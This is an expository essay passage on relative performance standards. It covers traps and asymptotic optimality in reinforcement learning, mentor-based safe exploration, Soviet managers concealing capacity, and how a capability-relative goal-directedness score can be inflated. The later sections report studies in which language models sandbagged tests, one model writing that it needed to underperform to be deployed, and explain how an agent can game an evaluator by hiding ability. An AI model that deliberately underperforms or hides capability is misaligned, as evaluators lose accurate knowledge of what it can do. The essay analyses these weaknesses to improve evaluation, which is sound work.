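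### Two buttons

An opponent who punishes one action forever is like an environment with a trap. Traps are a central problem in general reinforcement learning, where an agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action, and the environment's responses may depend on the whole history. The agent knows only that its environment belongs to some large class, such as all environments a computer could simulate.

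One standard for such agents is asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced in 2011. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy $\pi$ as asymptotically optimal if, for every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history the agent has produced before step $t$. As before, $V^\pi_\mu$ is the policy's own result and $V^*_\mu$ is the comparator, but both are now expected rewards from that history onwards, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The strong version of the standard requires the gap between them to approach zero with probability 1, while the weak version requires only that the gap's average over time does so.

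Suppose an agent has two buttons. The first leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the second leads to a reward of 0 forever. Leike calls these outcomes heaven and hell. Before the agent presses anything, $V^*$ is 1. If it presses the second button, $V^*$ falls to 0, because nothing it could do would earn any reward. The agent's own value is also 0, so the gap between the two is zero and the agent counts as optimal. After 100 steps it has earned 100 units less than it would have with the first button, but the gap is zero in both cases.

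Every policy is asymptotically optimal in this environment, including one that deliberately presses the wrong button. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents software for experimenting with general reinforcement learning, says more generally that once an agent is in a trap, no policy outperforms any other.

### Why asymptotic optimality leads agents into traps

Asymptotic optimality is hard in larger classes of environments, because an agent that stops exploring too soon may miss something better. Leike points out that the agent has to explore even the traps, since they might contain hidden treasure. He concludes that when mistakes can be irreversible, an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal.

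In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a precise version of this. They assume that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance, and that its actual environment is computable. They also assume that the actual environment contains no heaven, meaning the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent.

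Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible if a recognisable situation keeps arising in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least a certain probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the theorem implies that the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They call this loss incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose many abilities before it could no longer harm itself.

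The proof is easiest to follow for a plan that takes one step:

1. Suppose the agent tries a dangerous plan only twice, although opportunities to try it keep arising.
2. Imagine another environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the third attempt, and then gives the maximum reward for ever. This environment is also computable, so the agent must be asymptotically optimal there too.
3. The agent never makes a third attempt, so it has the same experiences in both environments. In the imagined one, it keeps passing up a value of 1. Because its actual value never approaches 1, the gap doesn't shrink to zero.
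4. This contradicts the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The same argument works for any finite number of attempts, so the agent must try the plan infinitely often.
5. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, provided the dangerous opportunities arise in more than a vanishing fraction of steps. They also report that all the asymptotically optimal agents they knew of explore this way even if the environment contains a heaven.

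One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump eventually. The fall would not count against the agent, because the standard compares it only with what is still possible afterward.

### Why theorists accept the weaker standard

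Cohen and colleagues contrast two standards for an agent. Asymptotic optimality requires it to eventually do as well as is possible from its current situation. Sublinear regret requires it to do as well as was possible from the beginning. Sublinear regret seems the better standard, since it would count pressing the wrong button as a failure.

But no agent can guarantee it. If the agent doesn't know which button is which, either choice makes it lose 1 at every step in one of the two possible environments. Tossing a coin gives it an average loss of 1/2 per step in both. The agent can't learn from experience either, because its first press determines its loss at every later step.

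Leike considers several other standards and finds problems with each. One is Pareto optimality, the dominance reading with expected reward in place of success and failure. Every policy meets this standard if the class contains all computable environments. Another is to maximise expected reward under a prior over environments, as Bayesian agents do. But the result depends on the prior, and an agent whose prior makes every departure from its routine seem to lead to hell may never explore. Leike concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only objective standard that is neither trivial nor impossible to meet, though he says to take it "with a grain of salt".

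Cohen and colleagues are more sympathetic to the Bayesian agent's caution. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will never give anything. If each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and trying again would lose more expected reward than it gains. An agent that then gives up isn't asymptotically optimal, since the action might start to give rewards at step 5,000. Cohen and colleagues consider giving up reasonable, given what happens to agents that never do.

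### Assuming that mistakes are reversible

The usual way to make low regret achievable is to assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Leike calls an environment recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|E^{\pi^*}\big[V^*(h_{<t})\big] - E^{\pi}\big[V^*(h_{<t})\big]\Big| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and the averages are over the histories that each policy produces. The condition compares an agent that has behaved optimally from the start with one that has behaved as badly as possible until step $t$ and then becomes optimal. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their prospects eventually disappears. An agent therefore can't lower its own comparator by much in the long run, and doing as well as possible from here becomes nearly the same as doing as well as was possible from the beginning. Leike proves that an agent that is asymptotically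 optimal on average has sublinear regret in such an environment, given some conditions on how it discounts the future.

The two-button environment isn't recoverable. Tit-for-tat is, as long as the agent looks further and further ahead over time, because one round of cooperation is enough to make the opponent cooperate again. If the agent always looked the same distance ahead, the loss from that round would remain noticeable. Arora and colleagues note that limiting the opponent's memory serves the same purpose as assuming a rapid recovery from mistakes.

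Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that some mistakes are irreversible, since a car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. They count standards that forgive past errors as one way of assuming that every error is recoverable, because an agent in hell is a success by those standards. Cohen and colleagues add that this assumption is unusually risky. An algorithm designed for a convenient pattern of noise often does only slightly worse than expected when that pattern is absent, but one designed as if every error were recoverable may fail catastrophically when some are not.

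### Asking for help

An agent can also learn about dangers from someone who already knows how to avoid them. Cohen and colleagues design an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee may let the mentor choose the action, and it is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more that way. Otherwise it takes the action it currently believes is best. They prove that the chance of deferring to the mentor approaches zero, and that Mentee's value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's.

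Mentee was tested in a 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, while deferring to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps.

However, the guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor starting from wherever Mentee is. If Mentee falls into a trap while following its own judgement, the mentor would do no better from there, so the guarantee still holds. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this danger and claim only that the agent's exploration is safe.

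Plaut and colleagues close this loophole by letting the mentor start from the beginning. Their measure of regret is

$$E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t)\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the agent's states and actions, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and $s^m_t$ are the states that the mentor would have reached alone from the same start. If the mentor would have gone to heaven and the agent goes to hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$. None of this is due to bad actions in hell, where the mentor would do no better. It is all due to being in the wrong state, which a standard that starts from the agent's current position ignores.

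Their algorithm works out what an ordinary learning algorithm would do in the current state. If the mentor has already chosen that action in a sufficiently similar state, the agent takes it. If not, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. An agent that had never seen the two buttons would therefore ask before pressing either.

Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the number of requests for help are sublinear, even if there are infinitely many states and some mistakes are irreversible. They believe this is the first such result. The proof assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known and fairly simple class, and that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as good in similar states. It also assumes that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, and so always recognises an unfamiliar situation. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to do this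 reliably.

The number of requests can also be very large. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a state, both bounds grow roughly as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

Ignoring constants, an agent that acts for a million steps would make about 32,000 requests if $n$ is 1 and about 530,000 if $n$ is 10. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent some data before it starts, so it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

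The agent cannot lower this comparator, because the mentor's course of events runs separately from the agent's. But the standard is only as high as the mentor's performance. If the mentor would press the wrong button, an agent that copies the mentor goes to hell with no regret. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can do better than a mediocre mentor and approach the best achievable reward. The result requires an environment with a finite number of states and a mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

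## Factory managers and language models that report their own capacity

A mentor's record gives an evaluator a standard that the agent can't lower. Without a mentor, the evaluator may have to learn from the agent what it could have achieved. The agent can then lower the standard by hiding some of its capacity, without giving anything up, unlike the trader who pays to have ice cream taken off her menu.

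### Why Soviet managers hid capacity

Soviet planners gave each factory an output target, and the manager's bonus depended on meeting it. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) reports that a manager whose monthly output fell one percentage point short lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, and in some cases up to 200%. The planners couldn't inspect every factory closely. In the early 1930s the State Planning Commission had a staff of only 900 (Berliner, *The Contribution of the Soviet Archives*).

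*The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) explains what managers could gain by understating their capacity. Suppose a factory can produce 120 units, and the manager earns a bonus of 0.4 for each unit above the target. If he convinces the planners that it can produce only 100, they set the target at 100, and he earns a bonus of 8 by producing 120. If he admits that it can produce 120, they set the target at 120 and he earns no bonus. The lower target also protects him against bad luck, since output could fall by a sixth and he would still meet it.

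The planners could have removed this temptation by abolishing targets and paying for output alone, but Weitzman says they needed targets to coordinate the economy. If one factory makes parts for another, a shortage can be a disaster and extra parts are almost worthless, so planners have to know roughly how much each factory will produce.

Historians have found plenty of concealment in the Soviet archives. Gregory and Markevich (2002) studied the records of the commissariats (ministries) for heavy and light industry and describe a tendency to conceal information. The leadership's main remedy was to split the commissariats up. Berliner, who had studied Soviet managers since the 1950s, largely through interviews with émigrés, concludes that the archives confirm the earlier picture. He also reports Harrison's finding that defence contractors concealed their costs and withheld information from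 the military. These studies don't measure how much capacity managers hid, which is hard to estimate because there is little record of what a factory could have made but didn't.

The opposite lie is better documented. Managers who missed their targets often reported goods that didn't exist, and Harrison analyses 88 such cases that Communist Party investigators considered proven. Managers had reason to understate their capacity before the planners set a target and to overstate their output afterwards. But a factory waiting for the missing goods would notice the overstatement at once, unless its own manager agreed to cover it up.

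### A bonus for admitting more

In 1971 the Soviet government introduced a new bonus scheme, compulsory for every enterprise, that was meant to make managers reveal their capacity. Weitzman describes three stages. The planners first announce a provisional target $\bar y$ and a provisional bonus $\bar B$. The manager then chooses his own target $\hat y$, which changes the planned bonus to

$$\hat B = \bar B + \beta(\hat y - \bar y).$$

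Finally the factory produces $y$, and the manager receives

$$B = \begin{cases} \hat B + \alpha(y - \hat y) & \text{if } y \geq \hat y,\\ \hat B - \gamma(\hat y - y) & \text{if } y < \hat y. \end{cases}$$

The rates must satisfy $0 < \alpha < \beta < \gamma$. Official guidance required $\alpha$ to be at least 30% below $\beta$, and $\gamma$ at least 30% above it.

Suppose the provisional target is 100, the provisional bonus is 0, and the rates are $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.6$. The factory can produce 120, and it produces that amount.

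| Manager's own target | Planned bonus | Adjustment for actual output | Final bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | +4 | 4 |
| 110 | 4 | +2 | 6 |
| 120 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 130 | 12 | −6 | 6 |
| 140 | 16 | −12 | 4 |

The manager earns the largest bonus by promising exactly as much as he can produce. Each unit he could have promised but didn't earns 0.2 instead of 0.4. Each unit he promises but can't deliver adds 0.4 to the planned bonus and then costs him 0.6.

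A manager rarely knows his output exactly in advance. Suppose it is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 140. Raising his target by one unit always adds $\beta$ to the planned bonus. It costs him $\alpha$ if he exceeds the target anyway, because one unit fewer counts as extra, and $\gamma$ if he falls short. To maximise his expected bonus, he should therefore choose the target for which

$$P(y \geq \hat y) = \frac{\gamma - \beta}{\gamma - \alpha}.$$

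With the rates above, this probability is one half, so he chooses 120. If the planners raised $\gamma$ to 1, the probability would be three quarters and he would choose 110. They can therefore decide how cautious his estimate should be, although a manager who dislikes risk will choose a lower target than the formula predicts.

Weitzman also considers managers who can make up a shortfall by working harder. If avoiding the effort of producing a missing unit is worth 0.5 to the manager, he will make the effort rather than lose 0.6. The 0.5 then replaces $\gamma$ in the formula, and he chooses a target of about 127, which he has a one in three chance of reaching without extra effort.

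Weitzman recommends that planners set $\beta$ in proportion to the value of a unit they can count on, $\alpha$ to the value of an unexpected unit, and $\gamma$ to the damage done by a missing unit. He suggests that governments could use a similar scheme to get honest cost estimates from contractors on projects such as an experimental nuclear reactor.

Under this scheme, the manager could still gain by manipulating the provisional target. When he tells the truth, his bonus is $\bar B + \beta(y - \bar y)$, which rises as the provisional target $\bar y$ falls. If he could persuade the planners to lower it from 100 to 90 before they announced it, he would earn 12 instead of 8. He has a reason to set his own target honestly only because the planners have already fixed the provisional one.

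### Next year's target

Planners who know that a factory can produce 120 will want to use that knowledge to set next year's target. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls this use of current results an almost universal feature of economic planning. It creates the ratchet effect, in which the manager has to weigh a larger bonus now against harder targets later, and may decide to hold back.

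To see how strong it can be, suppose that producing 120 instead of 100 takes extra effort, which is as bad for the manager as losing 3 of his bonus each year. If he ran the factory for only one year, he would gain 8 and lose 3, so he would produce 120. Now suppose he runs it for five years, and each year's output becomes the next year's provisional target. The figures below are his bonus minus his loss from the extra effort.

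| Planners' rule and manager's choice | Year 1 | Years 2 to 4, each | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target follows output; he always produces 120 | 5 | −3 | −3 | −7 |
| Target follows output; he produces 120 only in year 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Target stays at 100; he always produces 120 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

When the target follows the previous year's output, an honest manager's five bonuses add up to 0.4 times the difference between his final year's output and 100. Anything extra he produces in the first four years raises one bonus and lowers the next by the same amount. He therefore does best to promise and produce 100 each year until his last, when extra output can no longer raise a later target.

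A slower ratchet also weakens the incentive. Suppose the provisional target moves only halfway towards the latest output each year, and the manager discounts future bonuses by 10% a year. If he stays in the job indefinitely, one extra unit this year raises this year's bonus by 0.4, but his net gain is only about 0.07 because his later bonuses are smaller.

The planners could remove the motive by committing never to base a factory's target on its own results. The 1971 scheme partly did this, since planners were supposed to set the figures for all five years at the start of each five-year plan and then leave them unchanged. In his first paper, Weitzman judged that this would greatly reduce the problem but not eliminate it, because managers would still expect good results to count against them in the next plan. The instructions also contained vague provisions for changing targets in extraordinary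 situations. In the past, authorities had sometimes adjusted incentive schemes to even out bonuses between enterprises, which defeats the schemes' purpose if managers come to expect it.

Commitment is hard for other organisations too. Laffont and Tirole (1988) explain that contracts are costly to write and nobody can foresee every contingency, so organisations leave some members with discretion, and those members can use whatever information the others reveal. Stopping them may even be wasteful. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* gives the example of a firm that installs new equipment and has to learn how much its workers can reasonably produce with it. The paper points out that adjusting the standard as the evidence comes in is efficient, but gives the workers less reason to work hard while the firm is learning.

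In university lecture slides, Grigoriadis blames the ratchet effect for the Soviet scheme's failure in practice. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that the effect depends on the circumstances. In laboratory experiments, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (*Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, 2011) found that workers held back substantially without competition in the labour market, but hardly at all with it. One likely reason is that workers who reveal their ability can leave an employer who exploits it, whereas Soviet managers had less choice of employer. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (*The Ratchet Effect*, 2024) found that senior managers' and executives' targets did rise after good results, but the evidence went against the hypothesis that this weakened their incentives, most clearly where long-term commitments were credible.

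### Measuring a language model against its own abilities

Language model researchers face a similar problem when they want to know how fully a model is using its ability. A poor result may mean that the model lacks the ability to do the task or that it isn't using that ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that even consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal.

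Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by testing a model's abilities on small tasks and using the results to predict how well it should do on a larger one. They define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{E[R_\pi] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c \in \Pi_c} E[R_{\pi_c}] - E[R_{\pi_0}]},$$

where $R_\pi$ is the model's result on the larger task, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the result of acting at random, and $\Pi_c$ is the set of policies with the model's level of ability. This is the ratio reading with the random result subtracted from both sides. A model that uses its abilities fully scores 1, however weak they are, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

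All the tasks involve simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In the simplest, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It may measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements have random errors of about 10%, so it should take several and average them. Everitt and colleagues work out what the model should achieve as follows:

1. They give the model a separate task, in which it only has to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors.
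2. They take the true heights of the blocks from the tower task and add errors drawn at random from those records.
3. They pick the two blocks that now appear tallest, and record the true height of the tower those would make.
4. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

Three other tasks are similar. In one, the model divides the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also has to build the towers, despite random disturbances and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. In the last, it must also measure the blocks. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each one 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks.

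Most of the models didn't use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they still appeared to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

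Everitt and colleagues tested whether long transcripts explained the drop in performance by having the Gemini models work through the small tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better on these than on the larger task, so length was not the whole explanation.

### How doing worse on the small tasks raises the score

The denominator of the formula comes from the model's own performance on the ability tests. Take the two-block tower with five blocks to choose from. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower 15 centimetres high on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. Suppose a model's ability tests predict 17.4 if it does its best, but it actually averages 16.8. The table shows what happens to its score if it does worse on the ability tests and exactly the same on the main task. (The model is invented, because Everitt and colleagues present their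 scores only in charts.)

| Effort on the ability tests | Predicted height (cm) | Actual height (cm) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort | 17.4 | 16.8 | 0.75 |
| Slightly careless | 17.0 | 16.8 | 0.9 |
| As careless as on the main task | 16.8 | 16.8 | 1 |
| More careless still | 16.2 | 16.8 | 1.5 |

A model that underperforms on the ability tests can therefore turn a mediocre score into a perfect one. Everitt and colleagues note that a score above 1 would indicate that the evaluator had misjudged the model's abilities, so an evaluator would notice a problem in the last row, but the second and third rows would look like honest results.

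The real results hint at the same effect. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when they only had to build a specified set of towers, but no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. If they had done worse on the separate building test and the same on the larger task, their scores would have been higher.

A model can score too high without deliberately deceiving anyone. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones, so a model that slacks on the large task will still show its full ability on the small ones. A model that is equally careless on both breaks that assumption and can score close to 1. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter made it do worse on the tower task, so telling it the same thing during the ability tests would probably also raise its score.

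Training could also produce this effect. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers might use goal-directedness as a training metric. If developers rewarded a model for a high score and included the ability tests in its training, the model could raise its score by getting worse at estimating heights. Weitzman's scheme avoids this problem because a manager who promises more and delivers it earns more. Under the goal-directedness formula, showing more ability can only lower the score unless the model also does better on the main task.

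### Whether models underperform on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance in tests sandbagging, and there is good evidence that language models can do it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes two experiments. In one, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it did, though it answered correctly under other instructions. In the other, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. According to the review, the model scored lower than it did without the warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

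*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test with a similar threat. The prompt tells the model that it has answered 10 questions correctly, and that developers remove certain abilities from any model that answers more than 10. It also tells the model to underperform covertly on such tests, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model would have chosen this strategy without that instruction. Because models also make honest mistakes, a wrong answer counts as sandbagging only if a second model reads the full transcript and judges the error deliberate.

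None of these studies found that a capability-relative score caused the underperformance. The models were following instructions or avoiding the consequences of passing a fixed threshold. The threats are closer to the ratchet effect, because they give a model a reason to hide ability that would count against it later. Everitt and colleagues didn't reward their models for a high goal-directedness score, so the inflated scores in the table illustrate a weakness in the measure rather than an observed result.

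If a model did exploit that weakness, an evaluator might not be able to tell from its answers. Psychologists look for below-chance scores when someone may be faking memory problems. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four possible answers each should get about 25 right, so someone who gets only 5 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small language models told to underperform favoured certain positions in the list of answers instead of avoiding the correct one. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), reports that Llama-3-8B chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%.

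An unusual preference for certain answer positions might reveal such a model. But it wouldn't help with the block tasks, where the model states a height instead of choosing from a list and needs only slightly larger errors to raise its score. A better check wouldn't rely on the model's cooperation. *Below-Chance Blindness* mentions earlier work in which researchers recovered hidden abilities by injecting noise into a model. If this can be done reliably, evaluators could estimate a model's capabilities even when its test results understate them.

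## When a relative goal rewards having fewer options

Some comparators give an agent a reason to hide its ability or throw away its options, and others don't. A small two-step example shows why they differ.

An agent can either keep a door open or close it for good. If it keeps the door open, it could earn as much as 10, but it expects to earn only 8 because it makes mistakes. If it closes the door, it could earn at most 3, and it will earn exactly that. Closing the door therefore lowers the agent's expected earnings by 5. Whether it also lowers the agent's score depends on when the evaluator works out what the agent could have achieved.

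### A comparator set before the agent moves

Suppose the evaluator uses the best value available from the start, which is 10. The agent's expected regret is then 2 if it keeps the door open and 7 if it closes it, so closing the door loses. The same reasoning applies to any set of policies. If $c$ is the comparator and $V$ is the agent's result,

$$E[c - V] = c - E[V],$$

so every unit that a policy adds to the expected result takes a unit off the expected regret. Minimising expected regret therefore ranks policies exactly as maximising expected value does.

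The comparator doesn't have to be correct to give the agent the right incentive. If the evaluator wrongly believed that 12 was achievable, the regrets would be 4 and 9, which are still 5 apart. The evaluator does need an accurate figure to judge how well the agent did.

A hindsight comparator can also vary with the weather, as the trader's did, as long as the agent's actions don't change its average.

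The result depends on using averages, since the trader who minimised her maximum regret changed her choice when the wholesaler offered umbrellas. It also depends on comparing every choice with the same figure. Buturak and Evren (2017), in *Choice overload and asymmetric regret*, model people who expect no regret from choosing a default option but may regret choosing anything else. Suppose the door swings shut unless the agent holds it, and the evaluator never counts regret for doing nothing. Letting the door swing shut then has a regret of 0 and holding it open has a regret of 2, even though the evaluator fixed the comparator at 10.

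### A comparator recalculated after the move

Now suppose the evaluator waits until the agent has moved, and only then works out what it can still achieve.

| Choice | Still achievable | Expected result | Regret against the start | Regret after the move | Ratio after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the door open | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Close the door | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

Closing the door now gives a perfect score. It lowers the agent's result by 5 but the comparator by 7, so the gap between them shrinks by 2.

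This gives a general test. Let $C_A$ and $C_B$ be the average comparators under two plans, and $V_A$ and $V_B$ the average results. Switching from plan A to plan B lowers expected regret exactly when

$$C_A - C_B > V_A - V_B.$$

A goal based on regret rewards a harmful move if the move lowers the comparator by more than it lowers the result. If no plan can change the average comparator, the goal never rewards a harmful move.

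A ratio improves when the comparator falls by a larger proportion than the result. Closing the door cuts the comparator by 70%, from 10 to 3, and the result by 62.5%, from 8 to 3, so the ratio improves. If the agent would earn only 2 after closing the door, its regret would still improve, from 2 to 1, but its ratio would worsen, from 0.8 to 0.67. The conditional goal "earn 10 if you can" is easier to exploit, because closing the door makes earning 10 impossible and the agent then succeeds vacuously, however little it earns.

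The test doesn't depend on how the agent lowers the comparator. If it keeps the door open and convinces the evaluator that only 8 was achievable, it lowers the comparator by 2 without lowering its result. A language model could raise its score this way by doing badly on the ability tests. The test also applies to gaining options. Suppose opening a second door would make 20 achievable and the agent would then expect to earn 12. Its result would improve by 4, but its regret would rise from 2 to 8, so it would leave the second door shut.

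### When a perfect agent would close the door

An agent that never makes mistakes would earn 10 with the door open and 3 with it closed. Its regret after the move is 0 in both cases, so, like the agent with two buttons, it has no reason to prefer either. It might still close the door for a trivial advantage, for example if its designers also prefer a smaller controller and the agent needs fewer states with the door closed.

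An agent judged in foresight has a positive reason to close the door only if it expects to fall further short of its best with the door open than with it closed. But if the evaluator uses hindsight, even a perfect agent can have such a reason. Suppose there are two boxes behind the door, one containing 10 and the other 6, and the agent may take one without knowing which is which. It can earn at most 8 on average. In foresight the comparator is 8, so a perfect agent's regret is 0. In hindsight the agent could always have taken 10, so its average regret is 2, which it can avoid by closing the door.

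An agent that cares about its result as well as its regret may keep the door open anyway. With Sarver's weight $K$ on regret, the open door is worth $8 - 2K$ and the closed door is worth 3, so the agent closes the door only if $K$ exceeds 2.5. If it also puts weight $K_0$ on regret measured against what it could have achieved at the start, $K$ must exceed $2.5(1 + K_0)$. Any positive $K$ is enough when the agent gives up only options it wouldn't have chosen, as the trader would by removing hot drinks from her menu.

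### Charging for each step

Comparing the agent with its best value from the start removes the reason to close the door, but it also penalizes the agent for bad luck. Suppose the wind shuts the door one time in ten when the agent keeps it open. The best value from the start is then $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 3 = 9.3$. When the wind shuts the door, the agent gets 3 and has a regret of 6.3, the same as if it had closed the door itself.

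An evaluator can treat these cases differently by judging each action against the options the agent had just before it. Let $V^*_h(s)$ be the most the agent can expect to earn from state $s$ at step $h$ onwards, and let $Q^*_h(s,a)$ be the most it can expect if it takes action $a$ first. The evaluator charges the agent

$$V^*_h(s_h) - Q^*_h(s_h,a_h)$$

for taking action $a_h$ in state $s_h$. Without the wind, the charges are as follows.

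| Choice | Charge at the door | Average charge afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the door open | $10 - 10 = 0$ | $10 - 8 = 2$ | 2 |
| Close the door | $10 - 3 = 7$ | $3 - 3 = 0$ | 7 |

The totals match the agent's regret against the start. This is always true. For a policy $\pi$ that acts for $H$ steps from $s_0$,

$$V^*_0(s_0) - V^\pi_0(s_0) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} E_\pi\big[V^*_h(s_h) - Q^*_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

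The formula is a version of the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for discounted rewards that continue for ever. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, leaves the version with finitely many steps as an exercise. The proof is short:

1. $Q^*_h(s_h,a_h)$ is the expected reward at step $h$ plus the average of $V^*_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$, the best value from the next state.
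2. If $r_h$ is the reward at step $h$, the average charge for that step is therefore $E_\pi[V^*_h(s_h) - r_h - V^*_{h+1}(s_{h+1})]$.
3. When we add up the charges, the best value from each later state appears twice, with a minus sign at the end of one step and a plus sign at the start of the next. These terms cancel.
4. What remains is $V^*_0(s_0)$ minus the expected total reward, since nothing is left to earn after the last step. The expected total reward is $V^\pi_0(s_0)$.

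When the wind blows the door shut, the agent gets no penalty, because $Q^*$ is an average that already allows for that risk. When the door stays open, the penalty averages 2, which makes the overall average 1.8. This equals the agent's average regret against the start, $9.3 - 7.5$. If the agent closes the door itself, it gets the full penalty of 6.3. Similarly, Vranas blames Adams for going to the cinema but not for having a car that breaks down.

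The charges have to measure the whole value of the agent's options. The planner's three grades of policy also apply at every step, but the courier could throw away her ferry money without penalty because her grade stayed the same. The evaluator must also add up the charges, because an agent that has closed the door appears perfect if the evaluator counts only the latest one.

It may seem too much to attribute all 7 to closing the door, since the agent would have earned only 8 behind it. The lemma also allows the 7 to be divided differently. Kakade and Langford apply it by following the optimal policy's route and valuing each state by what the agent itself would go on to earn there. This attributes 5 to passing up an expected 8 and 2 to the mistakes the agent would have made afterwards, so the total is still 7. This method values the open door as an actualist would, and it requires the evaluator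 to know how the agent would have behaved behind a door it never went through.

### What the evaluator needs to know

Even the simpler charge requires the evaluator to know that 10 was achievable, which nobody can check once the door is closed. A wrong guess doesn't distort the agent's incentives if the evaluator uses the same guess whatever the agent does. But an evaluator may well correct its guess when it sees what is behind the door. Suppose it first guesses 4. If the agent keeps the door open, the evaluator discovers that 10 was achievable and the agent's regret is 2. If the agent closes the door, the guess stays at 4 and the regret is 1. The agent therefore gets a lower regret by preventing the evaluator from learning what was achievable.

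An evaluator can correct its estimates without creating this incentive if it keeps its accounts consistently. Let $W_h$ be its estimate, at the start of step $h$, of what the agent can still earn, with $W_H = 0$ at the end. If it charges $W_h - r_h - W_{h+1}$ for each step, the total is

$$W_0 - \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} r_h,$$

whatever the estimates in between. With a first guess of 4, the agent that keeps the door open gets a credit of 6 when the evaluator discovers the 10, then pays 2 for its mistakes. Its total is −4, which beats the 1 it would pay for closing the door. Lying later doesn't help either. If the evaluator starts at 10 and the agent persuades it after the first step that only 8 is achievable, the agent pays 2 immediately and nothing later. Soviet planners broke this rule when they raised a manager's target after a good year without giving him credit for the increase.

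This method again penalizes the agent for bad luck, because if the wind shuts the door, the next estimate of what the agent can achieve falls. To avoid that penalty, the evaluator has to find out what shut the door, and an agent that shut it can claim the wind did.

The agent can also still lower the first estimate, $W_0$, by closing the door before the evaluation begins. The evaluator then starts at 3 and never counts the loss. The Soviet manager who talked down his provisional target and the man who sold his boat before anyone needed rescuing both exploited this. Starting the evaluation earlier helps only if the agent couldn't have acted before the new starting point.

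### Standards that an agent can rig

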